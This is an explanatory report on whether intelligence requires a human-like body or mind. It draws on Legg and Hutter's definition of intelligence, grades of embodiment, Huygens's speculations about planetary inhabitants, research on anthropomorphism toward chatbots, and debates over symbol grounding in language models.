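# Whether Intelligence Requires a Human-Like Body or a Human-Like Mind

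## What exactly is being asked?

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) all ask whether intelligence requires a human-like body or a human-like mind. People have usually imagined other intelligent beings, from gods to robots, as having both. Since the mid-1980s, many cognitive scientists have worked with the idea of embodiment, which holds that a mind depends on a body that senses and acts. Some say that any intelligence requires a body. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, quotes the AI researchers Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who hold that intelligence requires a physical body and that an abstract algorithm is not enough. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues instead that a being could in principle think without ever having been able to sense anything.

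Some of this disagreement is about words. Ziemke found six notions of embodiment in use, and the loosest of them covers a rock. It helps to break the question into claims that can be true or false separately:

- Nothing can be intelligent unless it takes in information and acts on it.
- Nothing can be intelligent without a physical body.
- Nothing can be intelligent without a body that has to keep itself going.
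- Nothing can be intelligent without a body of roughly human shape.
- Anything as capable as a person must think in the way people do.

Someone could accept the claim about taking in information and reject the rest of the list, or reject all the claims about bodies and still hold that capable minds must think alike, whatever they run on. Each claim also has a narrower version about humans only. As Chalmers points out, Aristotle and Aquinas both held that humans cannot think without having senses, but allowed that angels can.

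Evidence for the narrow version is easy to mistake for evidence for the broad one, because people are the case we know best. Bakshi (2026), an attorney, goes further in *What General Intelligence Requires* and calls human intelligence the only general intelligence available for study, a sample of one. Crows and language models enlarge the sample only if they count as intelligent, which depends on how intelligence is defined.

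### A working definition of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reduced definitions from psychology and AI to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a kitchen.

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, which leads to a new observation and reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best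 strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will work this out after some rounds and change the guess.

The formal version adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

The agent, π, is formally a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is the same kind of rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ.

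K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) turns this length into a weight that halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The weighted sum, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence". A specialist such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores badly because it does very well in only one fairly complex environment and poorly nearly everywhere else.

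Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every case. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and they regard following that rule as part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats their work as a conscientious attempt at a definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The question about bodies and minds needs only the one-sentence version, which does not depend on the choice of weights.

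Legg and Hutter's definition requires inputs and actions, but not eyes, limbs or a brain. They allow any sensors and any means of acting, and they put no limit on an agent's inner workings. They would accept even an absurdly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. So anyone who adopts the definition has already granted that intelligence, or at least any intelligence that others could observe, involves a loop of inputs and actions, but has left the other four claims open.

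This report uses a purely behavioural definition of intelligence because one that required human capacities or a living body would settle the question before anyone had studied a crow or a robot. R. R. Gudwin, whom Legg and Hutter quote, disagrees with this approach and thinks that one has to examine a system's internal architecture as well as its behaviour.

The same definition separates intelligence from consciousness, which means having experiences. Legg and Hutter count consciousness in their measure only to the extent that it measurably affects performance. A living body might be necessary for feeling pain but irrelevant to proving theorems, and an argument that treated consciousness and intelligence as the same thing would miss that. The word "sense" can also blur the distinction because, according to Chalmers, it covers several things, including input from outside and a certain kind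 of experience. A camera gives a robot input whether or not the robot experiences anything.

### Four grades of embodiment

**An input-output loop.** The loosest notion of embodiment in Ziemke's survey requires only that a system and its surroundings can each affect the other's state. A granite outcrop in the Antarctic meets this condition, since the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of the wind. A useful notion of a loop must also require that the input affects which action the system selects. The loop need not involve movement. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that language models can have a linguistic counterpart to a physical body, provided they help determine how people use language and do not merely follow existing usage.

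Here, a **physical body** means one with sensors and motors that connect a system to the physical world, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks required. Being a physical object is not enough, since chairs and tables are physical objects too. Every program runs on some physical machine, but the machine is the program's body only if the program senses and acts in the world through it. The boundary is a little unclear. Ziemke declined to make sensors and motors a separate category because he found it hard to say exactly how a sensor differs from any other channel of influence.

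**A body that must maintain itself.** The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as systems that continually produce their own components. A car's parts, by contrast, are made by processes outside it. In 2003 Ziemke knew of no artificial system organised this way, though he did not rule out future ones, perhaps built from self-repairing materials. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) argues that only physical forces pose a real threat to a system's boundary, so it limits this grade to physical systems, which would exclude a simulated creature that "starves" on a screen.

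**A human-shaped body.** This is a special case of a body that resembles an organism. *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (2022) describes robots built like an ant, a dolphin or a bird as organism-like but not humanoid. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the odds were overwhelmingly against a neural network ever generalising as people do if it had no up and down and no front and back. Generalising as people do is a narrower achievement than intelligence. Ziemke adds that even if hands and legs matter to human thinking, the notion of a human-like body does not by itself explain why.

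The grades are not cumulative. A humanoid robot has a human shape but does not maintain itself, a bacterium maintains itself but lacks a human shape, and an animated figure in a simulation can look human without having a physical body. An argument that intelligence requires one grade may therefore not show that it requires another.

### Needed, helpful or enough

Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, asks whether a physical body is necessary for cognition, sufficient for it, or both. Embodiment in the looser grades is clearly not sufficient, since the granite outcrop and the chair have it and are not intelligent. The serious dispute is about necessity, but much of the evidence people cite bears only on the weaker claim that a body helps.

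A robot cricket illustrates the difference. Lund, Webb and Hallam, whose 1998 work Ziemke describes, fitted a small wheeled robot with two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears. Its body was otherwise nothing like an insect's, but this spacing alone reduced the internal processing the robot needed to respond selectively to certain sound frequencies. The experiment leaves open whether a robot without that spacing could have done the same with more computation. Chalmers similarly points out that visual imagery sometimes improves people's performance on mathematical tasks, but this does not mean that mathematics requires sight.

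A body could be necessary for thinking in two ways. The need is *constitutive* if thinking consists in what the body is doing at the time, and *developmental* if nobody could come to think without having had a body. If a woman who grew up with an ordinary body could lose all feeling and movement and still go on thinking, there would be no constitutive need for a working body, but there could still be a developmental one. Chalmers argues against the thesis that thinking requires *having had* the capacity to sense, which he words to allow for a thinker who has lost her senses.

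The constitutive claim is hard to test because a body can contribute to thinking without being part of it. According to a study by Kirsh and Maglio that Ziemke cites, players of the video game Tetris make some moves to help them reach a decision rather than to carry one out. One can describe those moves as part of the player's thinking or as an aid to it. Some philosophers say that anyone who concludes that the body is part of thinking merely because the two interact commits the "coupling-constitution fallacy."

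*The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) denies that this is a fallacy. Its evidence is a minimal model of an agent whose artificial nervous system is a different kind of dynamical system when it has a body and an environment than when it is isolated. The paper concludes that nonlinear coupling, in which effects are not proportional to causes, changes what the interacting parts are. That may be true, but the mathematics applies to anything that a nervous system interacts with in this way, not just bodies.

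Chalmers also distinguishes a weak thesis, that *some* thinking partly consists of bodily processes, from a strong one, that *all* thinking does. He finds the weak thesis much more plausible, but only the strong one would make a body necessary for intelligence.

### What would make a mind human-like

The claim about minds concerns cognitive structure, or how a mind is organised internally. Its vocabulary comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. Marr used the example of a cash register, where the order in which a shopper presents the items doesn't change the bill, and facts like this identify the task as arithmetic. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations (inner states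 that stand for things) it operates on. The implementation level concerns the material that carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to AI.

Sorting a list illustrates the levels. One way to sort 7, 2, 9, 4 is to take each number in turn and insert it in its place among those already sorted, which gives 7, then 2 7, then 2 7 9, then 2 4 7 9. Another is to split the list into halves, sort each half (2 7 and 4 9), and merge them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both methods produce the same answer, so they match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A laptop and a clerk with index cards can both use the merging method, in which case they follow the same procedure using different materials.

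Nobody could tell from the final answer alone which method produced it, but the time taken would show the difference. On a shuffled list of a thousand numbers, the sliding method makes about 250,000 comparisons on average, and the merging method makes fewer than 10,000. Ku and colleagues explain that cognitive psychologists similarly infer mental procedures from reaction times and patterns of error.

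"Thinking like a person" can therefore mean giving the same answers, using the same method, or being made of the same material. A machine may give the same correct answers as people by a different method, and a machine made of silicon may use the same method. The claim that intelligence requires a human-like mind is interesting as a claim about method, or algorithm, since brains and chips are clearly made of different materials.

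### Language models and their extensions

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unhappiness", for example, can become "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list using earlier tokens, so "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training on enormous quantities of text nudges the network's adjustable numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, and they train reasoning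 models to produce intermediate steps before responding. Engineers know the hardware, the arithmetic and the training target, but they cannot directly read off the procedures the network has acquired, which belong to Marr's algorithmic level.

Multimodal models also turn images, sound or video into tokens. Many of the most powerful current models are multimodal, so the text-only model is more a test case for theories of embodiment than a typical product. Vision-language-action models add movement. The network takes in camera images and an instruction, such as to put a cup on a shelf, and its output drives a robot, so the loop runs through a physical body. Chalmers mentions recent work that adapted representations from text-only models to bodily action with surprisingly little extra training.

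The table below places five cases on the four grades. A warehouse robot that drives itself to its charger does a little of its own upkeep, but people make and replace its parts. The crow differs from the person only in shape.

| | Input-output loop | Physical body | Body that maintains itself | Human-shaped body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
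| Chess program | Yes: positions in, moves out | No | No | No |
| Text-only language model | Yes: text in, text out | No | No | No |
| Warehouse robot | Yes | Yes | No | No, in the usual wheeled designs |

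## Why have people pictured other minds as human?

The Greek poet Xenophanes, who lived in the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE, pointed out that gods tend to look like their worshippers. Ethiopians said their gods were black and snub-nosed, and Thracians said theirs had blue eyes and red hair. In lines that *A Systematic Xenophanes* (2013) translates, he adds that if horses, oxen and lions had hands and could draw, horses would draw their gods as horses and oxen would draw theirs as oxen. The lines are probably satirical, but they also contain the argument that nobody can learn much about the gods from a picture that changes with the painter.

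One of these peoples could still have been right by luck. But Xenophanes went further and described a greatest god "not at all like mortals in body or in thought", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* translates him. Even so, this god perceives, thinks and shakes all things by thinking, which sounds rather like a human mind with the limits removed. Xenophanes also said that no one would ever know the truth about the gods for certain, which presumably applies to his own description.

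### Hands and intelligence

Xenophanes imagined that horses could make art if they had hands. The philosopher Anaxagoras (about 500–428 BCE) apparently thought that hands also explain why humans are the most intelligent animals. His book survives only in fragments, and Aristotle reports this view in *On the Parts of Animals*.

Aristotle argued that humans have hands because they are intelligent, not the other way around. He said that nature acts as a prudent person would and gives each organ to an animal that can use it. In his comparison, it is better to give a flute to someone who already plays than to teach someone to play because they own a flute. He thought the hand suits an intelligent animal especially well because it is "an instrument for further instruments" and can serve many different crafts.

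The flute comparison works only if something distributes organs with their future use in mind. In his introduction to Aristotle's *Parts of animals* (1882), the translator William Ogle set out the rival materialist view, in which one animal among millions of possibilities happened to develop a hand, used it and so became intelligent. Evolutionary theory also needs nothing to distribute organs, but it allows hands and intelligence to promote each other. Slightly better hands can give a slightly larger brain a net advantage, and a larger brain can in turn make better hands more useful.

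Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, looked for traces of this in 95 living and fossil primate species. They compared the lengths of a bone at the base of the thumb and the matching bone of the index finger, since a relatively long thumb helps with gripping small objects. After allowing for the similarity between closely related species, they found that species with relatively longer thumbs tended to have larger brains, even when they left out humans and their extinct relatives. Most species on the human line have much longer thumbs than expected from the rest of their hand, but their brain size accounts for nearly all of the difference. The 28 living species that people have seen using tools followed the general pattern.

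A correlation like this can't show whether hands or brains came first, and brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. But it suggests that Anaxagoras was right to connect hands with intelligence in primates. Even if hands came first, that would only show that intelligence needed them to develop in one branch of the animal kingdom. Elephants' ancestors could have developed intelligence in a different way, and a person who loses both hands does not become less intelligent.

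### Huygens and the astronomers of Jupiter

Anaxagoras also believed in innumerable other worlds, which had the same structure as ours, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaxagoras* (2007). Democritus, who thought everything arose from atoms moving in a void, expected more variety. Some of his worlds had no sun or moon, and some had no living things. *Uniformity and Diversity of Nature in 17th Century Treatises* (Knight, 1967) recounts how seventeenth-century scientists revived the idea of many worlds but mostly dropped the variety.

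In *Cosmotheoros* (1698), published in English as *The Celestial Worlds Discover'd*, the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens made the most detailed attempt to work out what the inhabitants of other planets would be like. Huygens had discovered Saturn's largest moon and built the first accurate pendulum clock. According to *The Uncertain Heavens* (Aldersey-Williams, 2020), he began the book in the late 1680s, when he was often ill and isolated in The Hague, and arranged for it to be published only after his death because he feared censure.

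Huygens claimed to offer only probable guesses, and he reached them by analogy. Anyone who had watched the dissection of a dog, he wrote, would expect to find a heart, lungs and guts inside an ox. In the same way, he reasoned, the planets resemble the Earth in being round and orbiting the sun, so they probably also have inhabitants. But dogs and oxen visibly eat, breathe and bleed, which are good reasons to expect similar organs. Huygens knew that Jupiter had moons and what he took to be clouds, and neither is much evidence that anyone lives there. He also pointed to America, where God could have created animals nothing like Europe's but had given them the same feet, wings, hearts and lungs. Biologists would now explain that resemblance by common ancestry, which animals on Jupiter presumably would not share.

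**Rational observers.** Huygens thought that the Earth "would have too much the advantage" over the other planets if it alone had a creature with reason. Knight describes this as a principle of fairness, or of sufficient reason, since Huygens saw no reason for the Earth to be the exception. Smit (2014), in *'Een filosofisch geschriftje'*, puts more weight on Huygens's belief that God creates nothing without a purpose. Huygens admitted that this belief alone did not show that the planets were inhabited, because God might have made them for his own contemplation. His argument therefore depends mainly on the fairness principle. But nature need not be fair, and Huygens did not apply the principle consistently, since he thought that the Sun and Moon were uninhabited.

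**Astronomy.** He regarded the study of nature as the main thing that sets people above animals, so he concluded that planets equal in dignity to Earth had to have astronomers. He added that fear of eclipses was said to have started astronomy on Earth, and that Jupiter's and Saturn's inhabitants would see eclipses every day. He raised the objection that not one European in a hundred thousand took up such studies, and he believed that no other continent had made any advances in astronomy. He answered that the love of knowledge is natural and that God would not have given it to people for nothing. Yet by his own account, humans had reason for many ages before they had even the rudiments of astronomy. The rest of his argument depends on this step, so at most it describes a rational species that happens to have become scientific.

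**Instruments, geometry and writing.** The argument is stronger here. To measure the positions of stars, an astronomer needs a solid instrument with a marked scale, and dividing a circle into equal parts requires some geometry and arithmetic. Astronomers also need written records to track changes that take longer than a lifetime. Huygens notes that the pole star was more than 12 degrees from the celestial pole in the time of Hipparchus, about 1,820 years earlier, but only a little over 2 degrees from it in his own day.

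But durable records don't have to be written, and cutting tools don't have to be the saw, axe, plane, mallet and file, all of which he gave them. He handled telescopes more carefully. He suggested that the inhabitants might have lenses, or eyes so sharp that they needed none, but declined to commit himself for fear that readers would laugh at the idea and dismiss his other conjectures too. If he had treated every tool this way, he would have had to ask what each one was for and what else could do the job.

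Huygens argued that the inhabitants of other planets must be able to use their instruments, so they must have hands "or some other Member, as convenient for all those uses". This argument requires only a suitable limb, which need not be a hand. Huygens then considered an elephant's trunk, which can pick up very small things, and birds' bills, which can build nests. Neither seemed to him to match fingers and a thumb, which can stretch, turn, grip and feel objects in the dark. He thought something equally convenient would be "no easy matter". He was probably right that a good manipulator is hard to design, but he judged the alternatives by how well they did the jobs that people do with hands, using tools made to fit hands.

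Huygens also imagined people with hooves. He thought they might have designed cities in their heads but could never have built them, and that they would have talked only about food, marriage and staying alive. Being unable to build a city is a practical limit, and Huygens accepts that the hoofed people could think. But his claim that they would have had no knowledge worth discussing amounts to Anaxagoras's view that a mind without hands would never develop very far, and he gives no separate argument for it.

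**Feet and upright posture.** He listed the ways in which animals move, such as walking, flying, creeping and swimming, and could not conceive of any others. He thought walking as people do best suited settled, sociable astronomers, unless the inhabitants had learned to fly. He also thought they would probably stand upright so that they could look at the stars more easily. But an animal with eyes on the top of its head could watch the sky from all fours, so he was basing the posture on human astronomers.

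He argued similarly about the senses. Animals need to find food and notice danger from a distance, and light is very useful for both, so he concluded that animals on other planets have at least two eyes, which work as eyes do on Earth. He allowed that there might have been more than five senses but thought any others would be superfluous. But some fish can detect electric fields in murky water, where eyes are of little use.

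**Society.** Huygens reasonably argues that the inhabitants must live together and help each other, because writing and metalwork are hard to invent alone. But within a few pages he also gives them conversation, love affairs, jokes, houses and ships with anchors and pulleys, without asking whether astronomy requires them. He includes the jokes and love affairs for the sake of fairness again, because leaving them out would give people on Earth too great an advantage.

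The chain supports something like the second grade of embodiment, a physical body with sensors and some means of fine manipulation. It gives no reason to expect human proportions, as Huygens said. He thought the inhabitants might have wool or feathers, and he rejected external skeletons like those of lobsters only because they would stiffen the fingers. He called it "a very ridiculous opinion" that a rational soul could live only in a human shape, and suggested that people think their own figure the handsomest because they are used to it.

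He then confessed that he shared the prejudice he had argued against and could not picture a reasonable soul in another shape "without horror". He described a creature that was human except for a neck four times as long and round eyes five or six times as big and set farther apart. He could not look at it without aversion, though he could "give no account" of his dislike. This may be why he reintroduced so much of the human body, one useful part at a time.

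### Would reason be the same on Jupiter?

Huygens separately argued that reason must be the same everywhere, in morals as well as in science. He thought that what people call just and generous could not be villainy on Mars, because the Creator wants all creatures to survive, and a contrary kind of reason would destroy the societies it was meant to protect.

He weakened this almost at once by allowing that the inhabitants might have somewhat different principles about friendship, anger or modesty. Later he imagined planets with so much plenty that nobody wants to steal, and people who may not know hatred. These concessions are sensible, because what keeps a society together depends on how its members live. For example, animals whose young can fend for themselves from birth could do without the parental devotion that human children need.

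Geometry gave him firmer ground. Its principles do not vary with place or with what anyone wants, so a theorem about circles holds on Saturn too. He thought the same was true of music, and his own example shows where the argument stops. A singer starts on C, goes up a fourth to F, down a minor third to D, up a fourth to G and down a fifth to C again. If each interval is perfectly in tune, the pitch changes by these ratios:

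4/3 × 5/6 × 4/3 × 2/3 = 160/162 = 80/81

The singer therefore finishes slightly below the starting note, and after nine rounds the voice has dropped by nearly a whole tone. The arithmetic is the same on any planet. But Huygens explains that singers adjust the intervals because listeners remember the first note and will not tolerate the drift. That explanation depends on human hearing, and a listener on Jupiter might not mind the drift.

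Huygens's argument about geometry also has a gap. He wrote that reason on other planets must be exactly the same and "go the same way to work with ours". The nature of geometry ensures that two correct geometers will agree about a triangle, but they could reach the answer by different steps. In David Marr's terms, Huygens drew a conclusion about the algorithmic level from an argument about the computational level. He needed a further reason why only one method works, or why any learner would arrive at the same one. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky later offered reasons of this kind for extraterrestrials.

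### Minds that were meant to be different

Other writers had tried to describe minds that work differently from human ones. The angels in Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae* have no bodies, do not learn through senses, and do not reason step by step. A person who knows a principle still has to work out what follows from it, whereas an angel sees the consequences in the principle itself. Huygens missed the possibility that two minds, such as an angel and a geometer, could accept all the same theorems but come to know them in very different ways.

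Most writers on the planets were less adventurous. The English cleric John Wilkins suggested in the seventeenth century that planetary creatures might be midway between men and angels. The French author Bernard de Fontenelle thought it absurd to imagine what they were like, but he still gave Venus amorous inhabitants and Saturn phlegmatic ones to suit their climates. Knight suspects that the claim that such beings were not men was largely verbal, a way to avoid trouble with the churches. He also explains why these writers could not make the inhabitants very different from us. Wilkins was arguing by analogy, from the observed likeness between the Earth and the Moon to further likenesses, and his argument would collapse if the inhabitants were altogether different.

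Immanuel Kant argued in *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755) that the mind depends on what the body is made of. Aldersey-Williams considers Huygens's ideas important to this work. Kant reasoned, roughly, that a mind receives its impressions through a body, and that coarse, sluggish matter makes thinking slow and confused. He thought only light, fine matter could remain active far from the sun, where there is little heat, so the inhabitants of distant planets should have finer bodies and quicker, clearer minds. He placed humans somewhere in the middle, and suggested that Newton would seem like an ape to the beings on the most distant planets.

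Kant took Jupiter's ten-hour day as a further sign, since its inhabitants would have to work quickly to get anything done. The astronomy was reasonable for its time, but he had no evidence that fine matter thinks faster. Unlike Huygens, he allowed a different body to make a difference to the mind, though only one of degree. His Saturnians do what people do, faster and with fewer mistakes, and none of them solves a problem by a method that a person would find strange. Kant also saw the vanity in this, and retold a satirist's story about lice that take the head they live on for the whole world and themselves for the masterpiece of creation.

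### Why projection comes easily

Huygens had reasons for his conclusions, even if some were poor, but people also see minds where they have hardly reasoned at all. Johannes Kepler thought the round cavities on the Moon looked too regular to be natural. Knight relates that he concluded from their shape that many rational creatures had built them as fortifications against their enemies.

People can see human minds in moving shapes, as the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). Their short film shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a small disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one gave an almost entirely geometrical description. The rest described living beings, nearly always people, and typically saw the large triangle as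 a bully chasing the other two. The timing and direction of the movements were enough to prompt these stories, even though the shapes had no human-like faces, limbs or voices.

Words can have the same effect. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords, broke the sentence up around them and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. If someone wrote "It seems that you hate me", the program could detect "you" and "me" with words between them, and ask what made the person think it hated them. It had no information about hatred or about the person. Weizenbaum later recalled that, although his secretary had watched him build the program for months, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it in private. He was alarmed that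 such a simple program could affect ordinary people this way so quickly.

The usual name for this habit is anthropomorphism, the ascription of human traits to something without sufficient evidence. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an explanation in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They named three factors that make people more or less likely to do it:

- **Available knowledge.** People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first. They may correct the first impression afterwards if they have a better model to replace it.
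- **The wish to predict and explain.** Treating a thing as if it had intentions is a quick way to anticipate what it will do, so people should do this more when it behaves unpredictably and they need to deal with it.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact should be readier to find it in pets, gods or machines.

The available-knowledge factor fits Huygens well, since humans were the only scientific species he could generalise from, and he knew them as one of their number. He was also lonely while he wrote, and missed the brother he used to discuss planetary inhabitants with at the telescope, but a theory about people in general can't establish why one astronomer thought as he did. A 2008 study by Epley, Scott Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo provides better evidence for the wish for company. People who said they were lonelier ascribed more human-like mental states to gadgets,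 including an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner.

Modern chatbots act on all three factors because they write fluently, their replies are hard to predict in detail, and they are always available to talk. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults about ChatGPT. About two thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it had experiences. People who used it more tended to ascribe more experience to it. Long use might encourage the belief, or people who already see a mind in the system might enjoy using it more. Those who ascribed experiences to ChatGPT were also more inclined to ascribe other mental states to it.

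People picture chatbots as human partly because of how the systems write. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), tracked 14 kinds of human-like behaviour over whole conversations. All the systems they tested expressed empathy and referred to themselves in the first person, and many of the behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges. In a separate experiment with 1,101 people, those who talked to a more human-like version of a chatbot came to see it as more human-like. The users were responding to features that were really in the text, but neither study was designed to test whether the process that produced the text resembles human thinking.

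People also project human traits onto other minds without noticing that they are making an assumption. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, though a creature with a separate evolutionary history would presumably desire its own kind. Yudkowsky suggests that the artists probably saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, and so never asked whether the monster would find her attractive. He doubts they reasoned that all minds are built alike and that the monster must therefore share their taste.

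## Can there be thought without senses or a body?

People may picture other minds with human bodies partly out of habit, but philosophers have also given reasons to believe that a mind needs senses. Several critics of language models rely on this idea. Chalmers sets out their argument roughly as follows:

- Thought requires senses.
- Language models have no senses.
- So language models do not think.

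The conclusion follows only if "senses" means the same thing in both premises. If any channel that brings in information counts as a sense, a language model has one, because it receives text. If a sense must involve experiences, such as how red looks, language models may well have none, but the claim that thought requires senses becomes a claim that thought requires consciousness. Chalmers adds a third meaning, in which a sense must produce picture-like inner states. He counts anything with at least one of these features as a sense, which makes the claim that thought requires senses as easy as possible to defend. But text input then counts too, so the argument fails. A critic could repair it by saying that thought requires other senses, such as sight or touch.

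### From Aristotle to Hume

Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and Aquinas wrote that everything in the intellect was previously in the senses. David Hume held that all our simple ideas first come from simple impressions, such as sensations. These claims differ slightly, because Aristotle required an image during every thought, whereas Aquinas and Hume traced thoughts back to earlier sensing.

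This does little to show that machines cannot think. Aristotle and Aquinas exempted angels, so a critic needs a separate reason to believe that a computer is more like a human than an angel in this respect. Hume was also writing about human nature. Part of his evidence was that people born blind have no idea of colours and people born deaf have no idea of sounds. This suggests that particular ideas depend on particular senses, but people born blind can still count.

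### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad considered AI programs that rearranged symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes, much as a child can follow the steps of long division without knowing what the numbers stand for. Programmers could read meanings into the symbols, but Harnad wanted to know how the symbols could have meanings that did not depend on a human reader.

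Harnad compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word leads only to more unknown characters, and looking those up leads to still more. A person who already spoke another language might eventually learn Chinese this way, as people who decipher ancient scripts sometimes succeed, because they know a lot about the world and how languages work. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone with no first language.

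Harnad's solution was to tie a basic set of symbols to the senses. A system would learn to recognise horses and stripes from the patterns they produce on its sensors. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Harnad suggested neural networks for the recognition step because they can learn which features distinguish categories.

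So even on Harnad's account, a system needs direct sensory contact with only some of the things it has words for. People also learn most of what they know about quarks and medieval popes from descriptions. How many words need a direct connection to the senses is a separate question.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that sensors alone do not solve the grounding problem. Linking the word "horse" to an inner image of a horse only connects one inner state to another, without explaining what makes the image stand for a horse. Harnad partly agreed, writing that such an image no more means its object than a camera's image does, and that a system must also combine names into descriptions and apply them correctly to things. But if the connection between words and things is what matters, senses may be just one way to establish it. Coelho Mollo and Millière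 conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Language models work with lists of numbers instead of Harnad's rule-governed symbols, but they still learn mainly from text. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intention about a real window, but a system that has only text encounters the words without the intention.

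They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used to say. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus does not understand her and cannot help.

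Bender and Koller's octopus story is about whether a system can learn what particular words mean if it has never encountered the things they refer to. The story cannot show that intelligence requires a body, because the octopus has a living body with eyes and arms, and Bender and Koller stipulate that it is extremely intelligent.

They also predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Those models had trained on far more than two people's small talk, but Bender and Koller had said that the quantity of text made no difference in principle, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would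 have to memorise infinitely many replies. That argument assumes that a system without meanings can only memorise, but a system that generalises from text can answer questions it has never encountered.

Bender and Koller's evidence from children points to a need for conversation rather than for sight or touch. They cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not learn German. The children saw pictures along with the words but had no one to talk to. Bender and Koller also restrict their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that other kinds of training might teach some meaning, so the argument does not directly apply to current chatbots, which developers also train on human ratings.

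**Words have histories.** Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute the view that the octopus's replies are meaningless, however useful they are. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while a student named Luke texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

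Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that sentence, so his knowledge of Peano cannot explain why the name refers to Peano when Luke uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who say that a name's history determines what it refers to. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer to things in the world too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers in the right way, and whether it would need some minimal intention to use words as others do.

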